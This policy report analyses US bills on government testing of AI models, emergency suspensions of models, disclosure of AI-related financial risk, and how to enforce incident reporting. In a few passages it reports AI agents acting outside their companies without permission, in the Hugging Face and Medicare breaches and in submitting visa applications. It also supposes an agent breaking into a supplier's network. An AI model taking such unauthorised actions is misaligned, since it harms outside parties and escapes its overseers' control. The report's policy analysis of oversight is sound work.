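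The Gottheimer–Lawler bill goes beyond reporting because the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government did not finish its review on time, the developer could deploy the model anyway. The deadline protects companies from an endless review, but a dangerous model could be released because the NSA was short of staff.

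The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in the tests before releasing a model, but the model would not have to pass them. The Energy Department could still delay a release by repeatedly asking for more information, because a developer could not deploy its model until it complied. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing.

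### Models that stay inside the company

A deadline tied to release can come too late for a model that the developer is already using. Suppose Larkmoor had finished its model on 1 February and its staff had used it ever since. The government would first get access on 1 June under the executive order, if Larkmoor volunteered, and on 11 July under Warner's bill. If Larkmoor never released the model, neither deadline would apply.

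During those months a spy could steal the model, or the model could act outside the company without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the president's Super Intelligence Force, gave this as a reason to consider mandatory incident reporting. His task force has until about 1 February 2027 to make recommendations.

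In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. ARI had described such a system in detail in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The August version borrows from the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would file confidentially every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change in the share of their research done by AI. It would cover only companies that had begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

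Each filing would include the share of computing power used by AI working on its own, and the share of that work that people had checked. ARI prefers these figures to estimates of the staff hours AI has replaced, because an inspector can check them against the company's records. The company would also have to show that its supervisors had enough time and information to check the work properly.

For example, Larkmoor might report in April that AI working alone used 20% of its research computing and that staff checked half of the results. In July it might report that AI working alone used 60% and that staff checked one result in 50. Larkmoor would have had no incident and released nothing, but an official could now ask who was making sure that the next model was safe. The figures would depend partly on definitions, because Larkmoor could report that staff checked far more of the results if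 glancing at a summary counted as checking.

A recent study of Anthropic shows why public information may not be enough. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining confidential research and performance data from unreleased models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, though it called that share uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up.

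Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily and removed some of the most important findings about risk from the public version, so sceptics have difficulty checking the conclusion. Some of them point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. METR, however, was confident that using more computing power in training did not explain the acceleration. Under a reporting duty, officials could see the withheld findings and ask other developers for the same figures.

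*Iron Makes Iron*, written by someone who works at OpenAI, warns that fear of self-improving AI could lead governments to treat any use of AI in research as a danger. That is a better argument against limiting such research than against requiring it to be reported. Its author also supports laws that would keep people in practical control of AI development, and a regulator could not enforce those laws without knowing how much control people still had.

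### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to shut off the models for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

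The department used export-control law, which lets the government restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, so it did not need the licensing power that the June order had disclaimed. But the government had published no rule on which abilities would lead to an export-control order or how developers could avoid one. American companies that used the models to find flaws in their own software also lost access to them, although the department's order was about foreigners.

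The government may have had a sound security reason for the order. It could have known about a threat it could not disclose, and a model that can break into banks may justify acting within hours. But according to Lawfare, the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic in February. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether Commerce was responding to the models or punishing the company.

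Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the administration pressured OpenAI to do this, and that OpenAI did not want the process to become the long-term default. This is some evidence that officials were worried about more than one company. But OpenAI was able to negotiate a limited release, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already using.

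The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, concluded that companies refusing the voluntary tests would probably face retaliation, and called the system licensing "in disguise". If Cato is right, developers will take part but may disclose as little as possible. A company that expects an honest test result to lead to an unpredictable shutdown also has a reason not to run the test. In its August plan, ARI tries to prevent this by promising that no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone.

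Two later proposals would limit this power. Under ARI's plan, named senior officials could stop a model at once, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. If that rule had applied in June, the government would have had to go to court by 15 June or let Anthropic restore the models. To win, it would have needed substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic's draft bill, which it confirmed in October, would let the government block a model only if a judge agreed and there was an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. ARI's version is better suited to emergencies because officials could act before a judge had read the evidence.

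### Delay, stolen weights, scarce staff and favouritism

If Larkmoor expected its new model to earn $2 billion a year, a 30-day wait would postpone about $164 million of revenue, and a rival might win some of those customers. Larkmoor could avoid much of this cost by giving the government access while it finished its own tests. Repeated reviews would be harder to manage, because the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would require a new one after each substantial modification. Four such updates a year could mean 120 days of waiting, or 240 if the NSA extended every review. Commerce could reduce the number of reviews by defining "substantial" as a change that makes the model much better at something dangerous.

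RANE also warns that limits on releases could help Chinese competitors. The best models have an estimated lead of four to six months over those anyone can download. A single 21-day delay would use up a small part of that lead, but a 60-day review could use up a third to a half of it. Delay can also hurt defenders, who may need the new model to find flaws in their own systems. Both the June order and Warner's bill allow early access for banks and utilities, which would help them without also giving attackers the model.

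Handing over model weights creates another copy for spies to steal. Warner's bill requires developers to provide the weights, but the subsection requiring this contains no rules on how the NSA must store them. The June order calls for protection against hackers and disloyal insiders, among other safeguards. The NSA is experienced at keeping secrets, but it has lost some dangerous ones, including a stolen hacking tool that criminals used in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

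The government may not need its own copy of the model for most tests. Larkmoor could keep the weights on its own computers and let testers use the model there with the safeguards switched off. Testers might need the weights to study how much a thief could change the model, but they could do that on Larkmoor's premises. Congress could require agencies to explain in writing why they need a copy before taking one.

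With too few testers, a government review could delay a model's release without producing any warning. The Commerce Department's testing centre is small and, according to the Associated Press, lost two directors in 2026, so it is poorly placed to take on more work. The NSA has far more resources, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the Commerce centre should lead the evaluations and that Congress should define each agency's role. Gottheimer argues that outside testing firms cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

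Warner's test environment would ease the shortage by moving some of the work to software suppliers, who know their own products better than any agency does. If the NSA still ran out of time, a short notice of Larkmoor's own findings would be more useful than an unfinished government test.

Favouritism is the hardest of these problems to solve, because an administration that controls a company's release date can demand other things in return. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could start with reasonable safety requests and move on to restricting what models may say. If the law only required developers to give the government access, officials would have less power to bargain, since a developer could release its model when the waiting period ended. If Congress also wanted to let officials block models, it could require them to apply the same published criteria to every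 company, give written reasons and allow a quick hearing before a judge. Officials could show the judge classified evidence in private. They could still favour a company by choosing not to block its dangerous model, and no court would hear about that unless someone else had the right to see the test results.

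## How would regulators collect data on AI's financial risks?

Public filings show much of what AI companies have rented, guaranteed and promised to buy, and part of what banks, insurers and funds have lent them, but nobody has to match the two sets of information. Two Senate bills from 2026 would each fill gaps in one set.

### What public filings show

Publicly traded companies file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter. In the notes to those accounts, US accounting rules require a company to describe large leases that have not yet begun and to state the most it might have to pay under its guarantees. If it has a stake in a special-purpose vehicle that it does not consolidate, meaning that it leaves the vehicle's assets and debts out of its own totals, it must also state the most it could lose there. The seven companies in the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion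 total are all publicly traded, so a patient investor can find many of their commitments.

A company can report one figure for all its future leases without naming the landlords or the landlords' lenders, which makes those parties harder to identify. Until 2021, most listed companies had to list their debts, leases and purchase commitments in a single table, sorted by when the payments were due. The SEC dropped this requirement because most of the figures appeared elsewhere in the filings, and readers now have to assemble the table themselves.

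Filings can also leave out whatever is too small to matter to a company's own investors. Suppose a technology company with $400 billion of annual revenue guarantees $2 billion of one vehicle's debt. It may reasonably decide that its shareholders don't need the details. But the ten insurers that lent to the vehicle may depend on that guarantee. A regulator would also want to know if five other technology companies had made similar guarantees to the same insurers.

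The vehicle often files nothing with the SEC, because it sells its bonds privately to large investors. Private AI developers also escape most of these rules. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic could raise vast sums without public filings, partly because a 2012 law raised the number of shareholders a company could have before it had to file. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, according to Faisal (2026) in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals*. But a developer that stays private can still avoid disclosing its guarantees.

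Lenders' filings are just as uneven. Life insurers list the bonds they own in annual statements to state regulators, and mutual funds publish their holdings. Banks publish only totals for broad types of loan, so a loan to a private credit fund is included in the total for lending to non-bank financial firms. Many private credit funds publish nothing about individual loans. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform argues in *AFR Endorses the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) that such funds can borrow too much while hiding the details from regulators and the public.

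### What OFR can already demand

Congress created the Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after regulators had struggled in 2008 to work out who had lent to whom. OFR can require a financial company to file reports, once or regularly, to help judge whether the company or its market threatens financial stability. If a company refuses, OFR's director can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over the data, and a federal court can enforce it. The director must first find in writing that OFR needs the data and has coordinated with the company's regulator.

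OFR therefore doesn't need a new law to ask banks and funds about AI. In a January 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to have OFR do this, according to Traders Union's *U.S. senators propose AI exposure disclosure bill for financial firms*.

The power covers only financial companies, which generally means firms that get at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities. In the earlier example of Larkmoor's data centre, OFR could question the bank, the insurers and the private credit fund, but not Larkmoor. The companies must also be organised under American law, so a fund registered in the Cayman Islands could fall outside the definition even if its managers work in New York. Before asking a firm for a report, OFR has to coordinate with the firm's regulators and, wherever possible, use data those regulators already have. OFR can only collect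 and study data, so it couldn't order a bank to lend less.

OFR has used its reporting power before, proposing in January 2023 to require daily reports on a large, poorly understood part of the market for short-term loans secured by bonds. It adopted the rule in May 2024, and the first firms began reporting that December, almost two years after the proposal. A single request for data could take less time than a permanent rule, but OFR would still have to explain to hundreds of firms what counts as an AI exposure.

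### The AI Bubble Transparency Act

Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *AI Bubble Transparency Act* in the U.S. Senate on 10 June 2026. The bill would give OFR's director 180 days from enactment to order all financial companies to report their AI-related debt and shares. It covers exposure to chipmakers, data centres, hyperscalers, smaller AI cloud companies, developers and data infrastructure.

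For each loan or bond, a firm would report the type, size, borrower, interest rate, term and collateral (the property a lender can seize if the borrower doesn't pay). It would also report the borrower's revenue, income and debts, including those off the balance sheet. For shareholdings, it would report similar details about the company that issued the shares. OFR could exempt small financial companies, such as banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and firms with less than $500 million of AI exposure.

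The $500 million test applies to a firm's total AI exposure, but if OFR used the exemption and 100 insurers each held $400 million of AI debt, $40 billion would still go unreported.

The larger problem is that the bill does not clearly require data showing how one firm's losses could spread to another. Its list of required data omits the guarantor of a loan, the tenant whose rent will repay it, and a bank's loan to a private credit fund that has lent to a data centre. Yet FSOC, the council of financial regulators, would have to publish a report on these indirect exposures within a year. OFR could fill the gaps, because the bill lets its director request any other information needed to evaluate AI exposure. Congress could make sure OFR collects this data by adding guarantors, tenants and loans to other lenders to the list.

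Some of the required data could be unreliable. A bank that lends $600 million to a private developer can insist on seeing its accounts, but an insurer that buys $20 million of the same developer's bonds may know little about which debts the developer has guaranteed. Lenders could therefore give OFR many different figures for the same company's off-balance-sheet debts.

The bill also provides for only one round of data collection. If OFR took the full 180 days to send its order, about six months would remain for firms to answer and for FSOC to analyse and publish the results. That would be tight, and AI borrowing has grown so quickly that the report could be out of date soon after publication. OFR could use its existing power to make the reports quarterly, but a director who disliked the exercise could stop after the first.

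### The AUDIT AI Act

Four members of the Senate Banking Committee, Democrats Mark Warner and Angela Alsobrooks and Republicans John Kennedy and Mike Rounds, introduced the AUDIT AI Act on 19 November 2026. The bill would collect data from borrowers by requiring the SEC to write disclosure rules for public companies within 180 days.

Companies outside finance would have to identify the joint ventures, special-purpose vehicles and other major debt arrangements that finance their AI infrastructure, both in annual and quarterly reports and when they offer securities. IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026) reports that these arrangements could include leases, guarantees and servicing commitments. The SEC would decide what else companies must disclose, which might include ownership stakes, debts, contractual commitments and the names of major counterparties.

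That decision will determine how useful the disclosures are. If the SEC required only each vehicle's name, an investor would learn that it existed but not how much it owed. If it also required the debt, the guarantee and the largest lenders for each vehicle, a bank supervisor could compare the company's account with the lenders' records.

Companies heavily exposed to AI would also have to add a standard section on AI risks to their annual reports. According to Faisal, it would cover dependence on other companies' models and on a few suppliers of computing power, as well as unpredictable costs for training and running models. The section could help FSOC find companies that depend on the same supplier, if they name it. A company would also have to publish its AI policy if it has one, and explain why if its board has no AI committee.

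A third bill deals with how financial firms use AI. Warner and Kennedy introduced the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026) on 6 August, and it went to the Banking Committee. They had first proposed it in December 2023, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Kennedy Introduce Legislation to Require Financial Regulators to Respond to AI* (2023). That version would have directed FSOC to coordinate regulators' response to dangers such as deepfakes and trading algorithms, and to find gaps in their rules. Barnabi explains in *Sen. Warner leads introduction of legislation to require financial regulators to address* that it would also have let the regulators of credit unions and housing finance oversee AI suppliers, as other financial regulators already could. Those powers could help regulators deal with a faulty fraud-screening model, but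 they would not reveal who had lent to the model's developer.

### What each bill would reveal about Hyperion

Hyperion, the Louisiana campus that Meta rents from its joint venture with Blue Owl's funds, shows how the two disclosure bills would fit together. The table assumes that the investors are large American financial companies and that the SEC asks for the details listed in the AUDIT AI Act. The bank in the last row is hypothetical.

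| Part of the deal | Today's public filings | AI Bubble Transparency Act | AUDIT AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds bought by Pimco and others | Only some holders, such as mutual funds and insurers | Yes, from each holder | The total and perhaps the largest lenders |
| Blue Owl funds' 80% stake | The overall split, but not necessarily each fund's share | Yes, from the funds | Probably, in Meta's filings |
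| Meta's 20% stake | Yes, in Meta's filings | No, because Meta is not a financial company | Yes |
| Meta's lease | Yes, though Meta can combine it with other leases | Only if OFR asks, or if it is collateral | Yes |
| Meta's guarantee | Yes, up to the maximum payment | Only if OFR asks, or in figures for Meta's debts | Yes |
| A bank's loan to a fund that owns some of the bonds | No, only within a wider total | Unclear | No |

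Regulators would need both bills to see which insurers relied on Meta's promise to cover losses on Hyperion's bonds and how much it covered. The AI Bubble Transparency Act would let regulators see that 30 insurers held the bonds, and the AUDIT AI Act would let them read the terms of the promise. Neither bill clearly covers the bank in the last row.

### One loan in three reports

Adding up the reports would exaggerate the danger, because several firms can report the same money. Suppose a private credit fund lends $1 billion to the vehicle that owns Larkmoor's second data centre. The fund borrowed $600 million of this from a bank and has no other assets. Larkmoor has guaranteed the whole loan. The fund would report $1 billion, the bank $600 million and Larkmoor $1 billion, a total of $2.6 billion for a $1 billion loan.

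The vehicle then defaults, and its chips and buildings sell for $400 million. That leaves a loss of $600 million, which falls on different firms depending on how much Larkmoor can pay.

| Who | Amount reported | Loss if Larkmoor pays $600 million | Loss if Larkmoor pays $300 million | Loss if Larkmoor pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor | $1 billion | $600 million | $300 million | None |
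| Private credit fund | $1 billion | None | $300 million | $400 million |
| Bank | $600 million | None | None | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$2.6 billion** | **$600 million** | **$600 million** | **$600 million** |

A regulator has to keep all three reports and recognise that they describe one loan. Without the bank's report, it would miss the $200 million loss in the last column, and without Larkmoor's, it wouldn't know that the bank's safety depends on an AI developer's cash.

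That is difficult if each firm uses its own names. The bank might record a loan to "Cobalt Credit III", the fund a loan to "LDC Ohio Holdings", and Larkmoor a guarantee for "Data Centre 2". An analyst could sort out this case with a few phone calls, but not 50,000 such entries during a market panic.

Part of the solution already exists in the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company in any country. Regulators developed it after the 2008 crisis, with OFR's help. If the bank and the fund both reported the fund's code, a computer could match their reports. The code would be less useful for finding Larkmoor. The system records a company's parent as the firm whose accounts include it, and companies often set up these vehicles to keep them out of their accounts, so the vehicle's entry might not mention Larkmoor at all.

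Each report would need the codes of the borrower, the guarantor and the main tenant. It would also need a shared number for the loan, because a vehicle may have several loans and Larkmoor may have guaranteed only one. A bank that lends to a fund would list the numbers of the loans the fund has pledged to it. The AI Bubble Transparency Act requires the name of the borrower or counterparty but not common codes. OFR could add them, and doing so before the first reports arrive would be much cheaper than matching names afterwards.

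### Should the reports be public?

If exposures were public, lenders could charge more to companies that had promised too much, and companies that expected their guarantees to be published might give fewer of them. But publishing a warning about losses could also cause them. If a report showed that an insurer had invested much of its money in a failing data centre, customers might withdraw their savings and force it to sell its other bonds.

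The closest evidence on how investors react to published risk data comes from bank stress tests, in which a regulator estimates how much banks would lose in a severe recession. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published results for each of the 19 largest US bank holding companies and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion, and no run followed. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. Share prices responded to the size of the gaps, which suggests that investors learned something new from the results. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) found that later US tests also gave investors new information, especially about riskier banks.

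However, the Treasury had promised capital to any of the 19 banks that could not raise it privately. Investors could therefore read bad news about a bank without concluding that it would fail. Nobody has made such a promise to private credit funds, so publishing each fund's AI losses by name would be riskier.

There is also older evidence that publicly naming banks can harm them. In 1932 the US government published the names of banks that had borrowed from an emergency lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (Anbil, 2018) found that depositors withdrew more money from these banks than from borrowers whose names stayed secret.

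Published results can also do harm by giving false reassurance. European regulators published stress tests of 91 banks in July 2010, and only seven failed. Ireland's two largest banks passed, yet four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. A public report on AI that left out loans to private credit funds could mislead investors in the same way.

Secrecy carries its own risk, because investors who can't tell strong borrowers from weak ones may sell both. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026 without any such report. The Nasdaq share index lost 10% in one week in November, according to Faisal.

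The evidence supports treating listed companies and lenders differently. Listed companies should publish the terms of their own leases and guarantees, as the AUDIT AI Act would require, since their investors bear the risk and already have a right to most of the information. Lenders should report their positions to regulators in confidence, and regulators should publish totals by type of lender and borrower. If a total covers only two or three firms, OFR should combine it with another so that readers can't identify the firms.

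The AI Bubble Transparency Act follows much of this pattern, because OFR would collect the data and FSOC would publish its findings. But OFR would also have to send the unredacted data to the chairs and senior opposition members of the Senate Banking and House Financial Services committees. The bill has no rules on how they must protect it, and the Constitution prevents anyone from prosecuting a member of Congress for reading it aloud in a debate. Congress could let the four members and a few of their staff examine the data at OFR without taking copies. Regulators' own systems aren't perfectly safe either. In 2016 hackers stole unpublished company results from the SEC's filing system, and traders used them.

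### Are more reports necessary?

Some of this information already reaches regulators. The largest banks give the Federal Reserve confidential details of individual business loans for its stress tests, and insurers report their bond holdings to state regulators. The SEC can also punish a listed company for misleading investors about AI. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on 30 October that "enforcement will be present" where disclosures fall short, according to National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus as the Limits of AI Bubble* (2026). That article advises companies to explain any deal in which they invest in their own customers.

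A good reason to require OFR to collect existing data first is that a bank shouldn't have to report a loan again in another format after describing it to the Federal Reserve. But when a bank lends to a fund, the Federal Reserve's loan data doesn't show what the fund has done with the money. SEC enforcement can't fill this gap, because its purpose is to stop companies from misleading investors. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) notes that companies remain free to take enormous financial risks as long as they describe them honestly. Even if a hundred companies did so, regulators might still not know that they all rely on the same guarantor.

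Disclosure under the current rules is also inconsistent. In December 2025 an SEC advisory committee recommended common standards. It cited figures showing that only 40% of S&P 500 companies made AI-related disclosures, while 60% considered AI a material risk. Mondaq's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the SEC's response as tepid. The committee focused mainly on how companies use AI, so its figures are weak evidence of the quality of notes on leases and guarantees.

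A more practical objection is that "AI exposure" could be defined too broadly or too narrowly. Under the AI Bubble Transparency Act, a pension manager might have to report all its Microsoft shares, although Microsoft also sells office software and those holdings are often public already. A loan to a power company that has built a plant for one data centre might not count, because the bill's list of industries doesn't include utilities. OFR could start with debt that depends on a particular data centre, cluster of chips or AI contract, and report ordinary shares in large technology companies separately. The total would be smaller, but it would show more clearly who would lose money if AI revenue fell short of expectations.

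The Trump administration is also reluctant to give FSOC a larger supervisory role. In remarks published by Mondo Visione, Bessent told the council in December 2025 that past efforts to protect the financial system had often led to "burdensome and often duplicative regulations". He said growth and economic security would guide the council's priorities, and criticised earlier annual reports for describing nearly every sector and major market as a vulnerability.

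Bessent's concern about cost applies more to limits on lending than to a request for data. His priorities also give him a reason to want the data. He told the council that stability benefits from rules that encourage credit to "strategic sectors". AI is an obvious candidate, and officials who want to encourage lending to it should know whether the lenders could survive a bad year. They might also find that any losses would fall mainly on shareholders and that no new rules were needed.

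Neither disclosure bill is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in January. Faisal reports that Warner is prioritizing AI safety legislation for the remaining weeks and hopes to advance the AUDIT AI Act soon afterwards. Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the new Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, so most bills will still need at least four Republican votes. The AUDIT AI Act already has two Republican sponsors, while Warren and Blumenthal introduced their bill without any.

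Even if the AI Bubble Transparency Act became law, officials who doubted its value would carry it out, and the Treasury Secretary would issue FSOC's public report. The requirement to show Congress the raw data is therefore useful despite the risk of leaks, because the committees could check whether a reassuring report matched the evidence.

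## How can a reporting duty be enforced?

A regulator enforcing a reporting duty has to punish companies for failing to report incidents it doesn't know about. If the hypothetical developer Larkmoor hides that one of its agents broke into a supplier's network, Commerce Department officials will notice nothing unusual, because a company with no incidents also sends no reports. The duty therefore works only if someone else might reveal the incident and Larkmoor would then lose more than it gained by hiding it.

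### When does it pay to report?

A company that cares only about money will report when:

**chance of discovery × penalty > cost of reporting**

Suppose an honest report would cost Larkmoor $40 million because Larkmoor would have to delay a release and would lose a customer. If Larkmoor thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught if it doesn't report honestly, the penalty has to exceed $400 million for honest reporting to be cheaper. If the chance is 25%, a penalty of just over $160 million is enough.

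The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation and count each day of a continuing violation separately. If the break-in came to light a year after the deadline, the fine could reach $365 million. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the expected cost would be at most $36.5 million, so Larkmoor would save a little by not reporting. The House's AI Kill Switch Act would allow $2 million a day, or $730 million over the year. That would raise the maximum expected cost to $73 million, and Larkmoor would report. The three state laws allow at most $1 million for a first violation, which would have an expected cost of only $100,000.

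Courts and agencies may also impose much less than the maximum fine. At a quarter of the maximum, the expected fine under the Kill Switch Act would fall to about $18 million, and Larkmoor would not report unless the chance of discovery rose above 22%.

Most companies will not decide this way. Their staff may want to obey the law, and a company caught hiding an incident could be fined and lose government contracts. But the law has to work on the companies that do decide this way.

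The table compares the daily fines in four bills with what two companies earn in a day.

| Bill | Breach | Fine per day | Share of a day's revenue at $500 million a year | Share of a day's revenue at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Failing to report an incident | Up to $1 million | 73% | 0.6% |
| FRONTIER Act | Defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million | 730% | 5.6% |
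| AI Kill Switch Act | Failing to report an incident | Up to $2 million | 146% | 1.1% |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Defying an emergency order | Up to $20 million | 1,460% | 11% |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | Releasing a model without giving the NSA access first | At least $100,000 | 7% | 0.06% |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Refusing to take part in testing, or releasing a model anyway | At least $1 million | 73% | 0.6% |

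A $2 million fine is more than a day's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but about 1% of a day's revenue for a company with $65 billion. A fine set as a share of revenue would affect the two more equally. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which could reach $1.95 billion for the larger company.

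The fine in Warner's bill would not apply to companies that hide incidents, because the Senate text makes incident reporting voluntary. The Senate text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill ties its fine to the Energy Department's testing programme.

Daily fines also discourage companies that have missed a deadline from confessing. Suppose Larkmoor misses the Kill Switch Act's deadline and new managers discover this 200 days later. Confessing could bring a $400 million fine on top of the $40 million cost of the report. Staying silent until the end of the year, with a 10% chance of discovery, has an expected cost of $73 million. Larkmoor would therefore confess only if it expected a fine below $33 million, a discount of more than 90%. The Act requires Homeland Security to consider voluntary disclosure when it sets a fine, but doesn't specify a reduction. A fixed cap on the fine for companies that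 confess before anyone asks would give them a stronger reason to do so. The cap would have to be high enough to keep companies from planning to report late.

A fine also requires someone willing to seek it. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general sue if they have opted in to receive reports, which helps if the federal government is reluctant to act. But a federal lawsuit over the same violation would suspend the state's case, and a binding federal settlement could end it. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore end a state's case by suing the company and settling for very little.

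### Deliberate ignorance

If a company has to report only what it knows, it can avoid reporting by not finding out. Suppose Larkmoor could spend $1 million on a review of whether its agents have entered other companies' systems. If the review had a 30% chance of finding something Larkmoor would have to report, and reporting it would cost $40 million, the review would cost $13 million on average, while skipping it would cost nothing.

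Courts have a partial answer in the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it, but said carelessness was not enough. So Larkmoor could argue that it skipped the review to save money and never suspected a break-in.

The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief. This test stops managers from ignoring evidence they already have, but it does not require them to collect evidence.

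Congress could fix this by requiring the tests themselves. To show that a company hid a bad result, an official has to prove what its staff saw, but an auditor can discover a skipped test by asking for the result. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to follow a published framework for assessing whether each model could pose a catastrophic risk, and Commerce would set minimum requirements. If an auditor had a 90% chance of noticing that Larkmoor had skipped a required test for a year, the expected fine could reach about $329 million, far more than the test would cost.

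The Act does not require a framework from smaller frontier developers, so they could still choose not to look for risks. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends that developers test their models against each of four categories of risk and publish a summary of the results. A testing requirement would still need minimum standards, because a company can avoid bad results by running an easy test.

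Record-keeping matters just as much. OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare breach because it had records of what its agent had done. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to keep audit reports for at least five years, and the largest would also have to keep the material behind their outside assessments. But the Act contains no general duty to keep logs of what agents do. The Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve a model's weights and activity data only after an emergency order. Larkmoor could therefore delete its agents' logs every 30 days, leaving investigators nothing to read.

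Congress could require developers to keep logs of agents' actions on outside systems for a year, and longer after a security alert. These logs may contain customers' private information, so the law would have to limit who could read them. Keeping them longer than five years would probably add little, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil fine. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that this period starts with the violation even if the government discovers it later.

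### Who could reveal a hidden incident?

**Whistleblowers.** Employees often know about an incident before anyone outside the company does. Suppose 50 people at Larkmoor know about the break-in and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the government. The chance that at least one of them tells is 39%. If legal protection doubled each person's chance to 2%, that would rise to 64%. But if Larkmoor told only three people, the same protection would raise the chance only from 3% to 6%.

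Larkmoor's staff could presumably use the FRONTIER Act's confidential channel for the public, but the Act would not stop Larkmoor from firing them for it. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have protected them. An employee or contractor who suffered retaliation could have got their job back, along with twice their lost pay and their legal costs. If the Labor Department took more than 180 days to decide their complaint, they could have taken it to federal court.

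The draft also prevented companies from using contracts to remove these rights. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements. CSIS finds that whistleblower protections are common in state and foreign frameworks, though New York's RAISE Act lacks them. Restoring these protections to the federal bill would therefore not be unusual.

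The draft protected people who reported what they reasonably believed was a violation of federal law on AI, so an engineer who warned officials about a danger that no law covered might have had no protection. Congress could extend protection to anyone who reasonably believes that a model poses a catastrophic risk. It could also offer informants financial rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Rewards would attract some weak tips, which officials would need time to check.

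**Independent auditors.** The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor and developer could not own stakes in each other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The licensed organisations that assess the largest developers would report at least every six months, sending each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not demand changes before officials saw it.

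These auditors would have access to the records that reveal a hidden incident, but the Act does not clearly require them to report one. Suppose Larkmoor's annual auditor finds a log of the break-in and no incident report. The auditor would probably have to describe the failure in its audit report, but that goes to Larkmoor first and may reach Commerce a month later. Licensed assessors must warn the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but only about imminent catastrophic risks. (The June draft allowed seven days and sent the warning to the attorney general.) Congress could close this gap by requiring both kinds of auditor to tell Commerce within 72 hours about any reportable incident the company has not reported.

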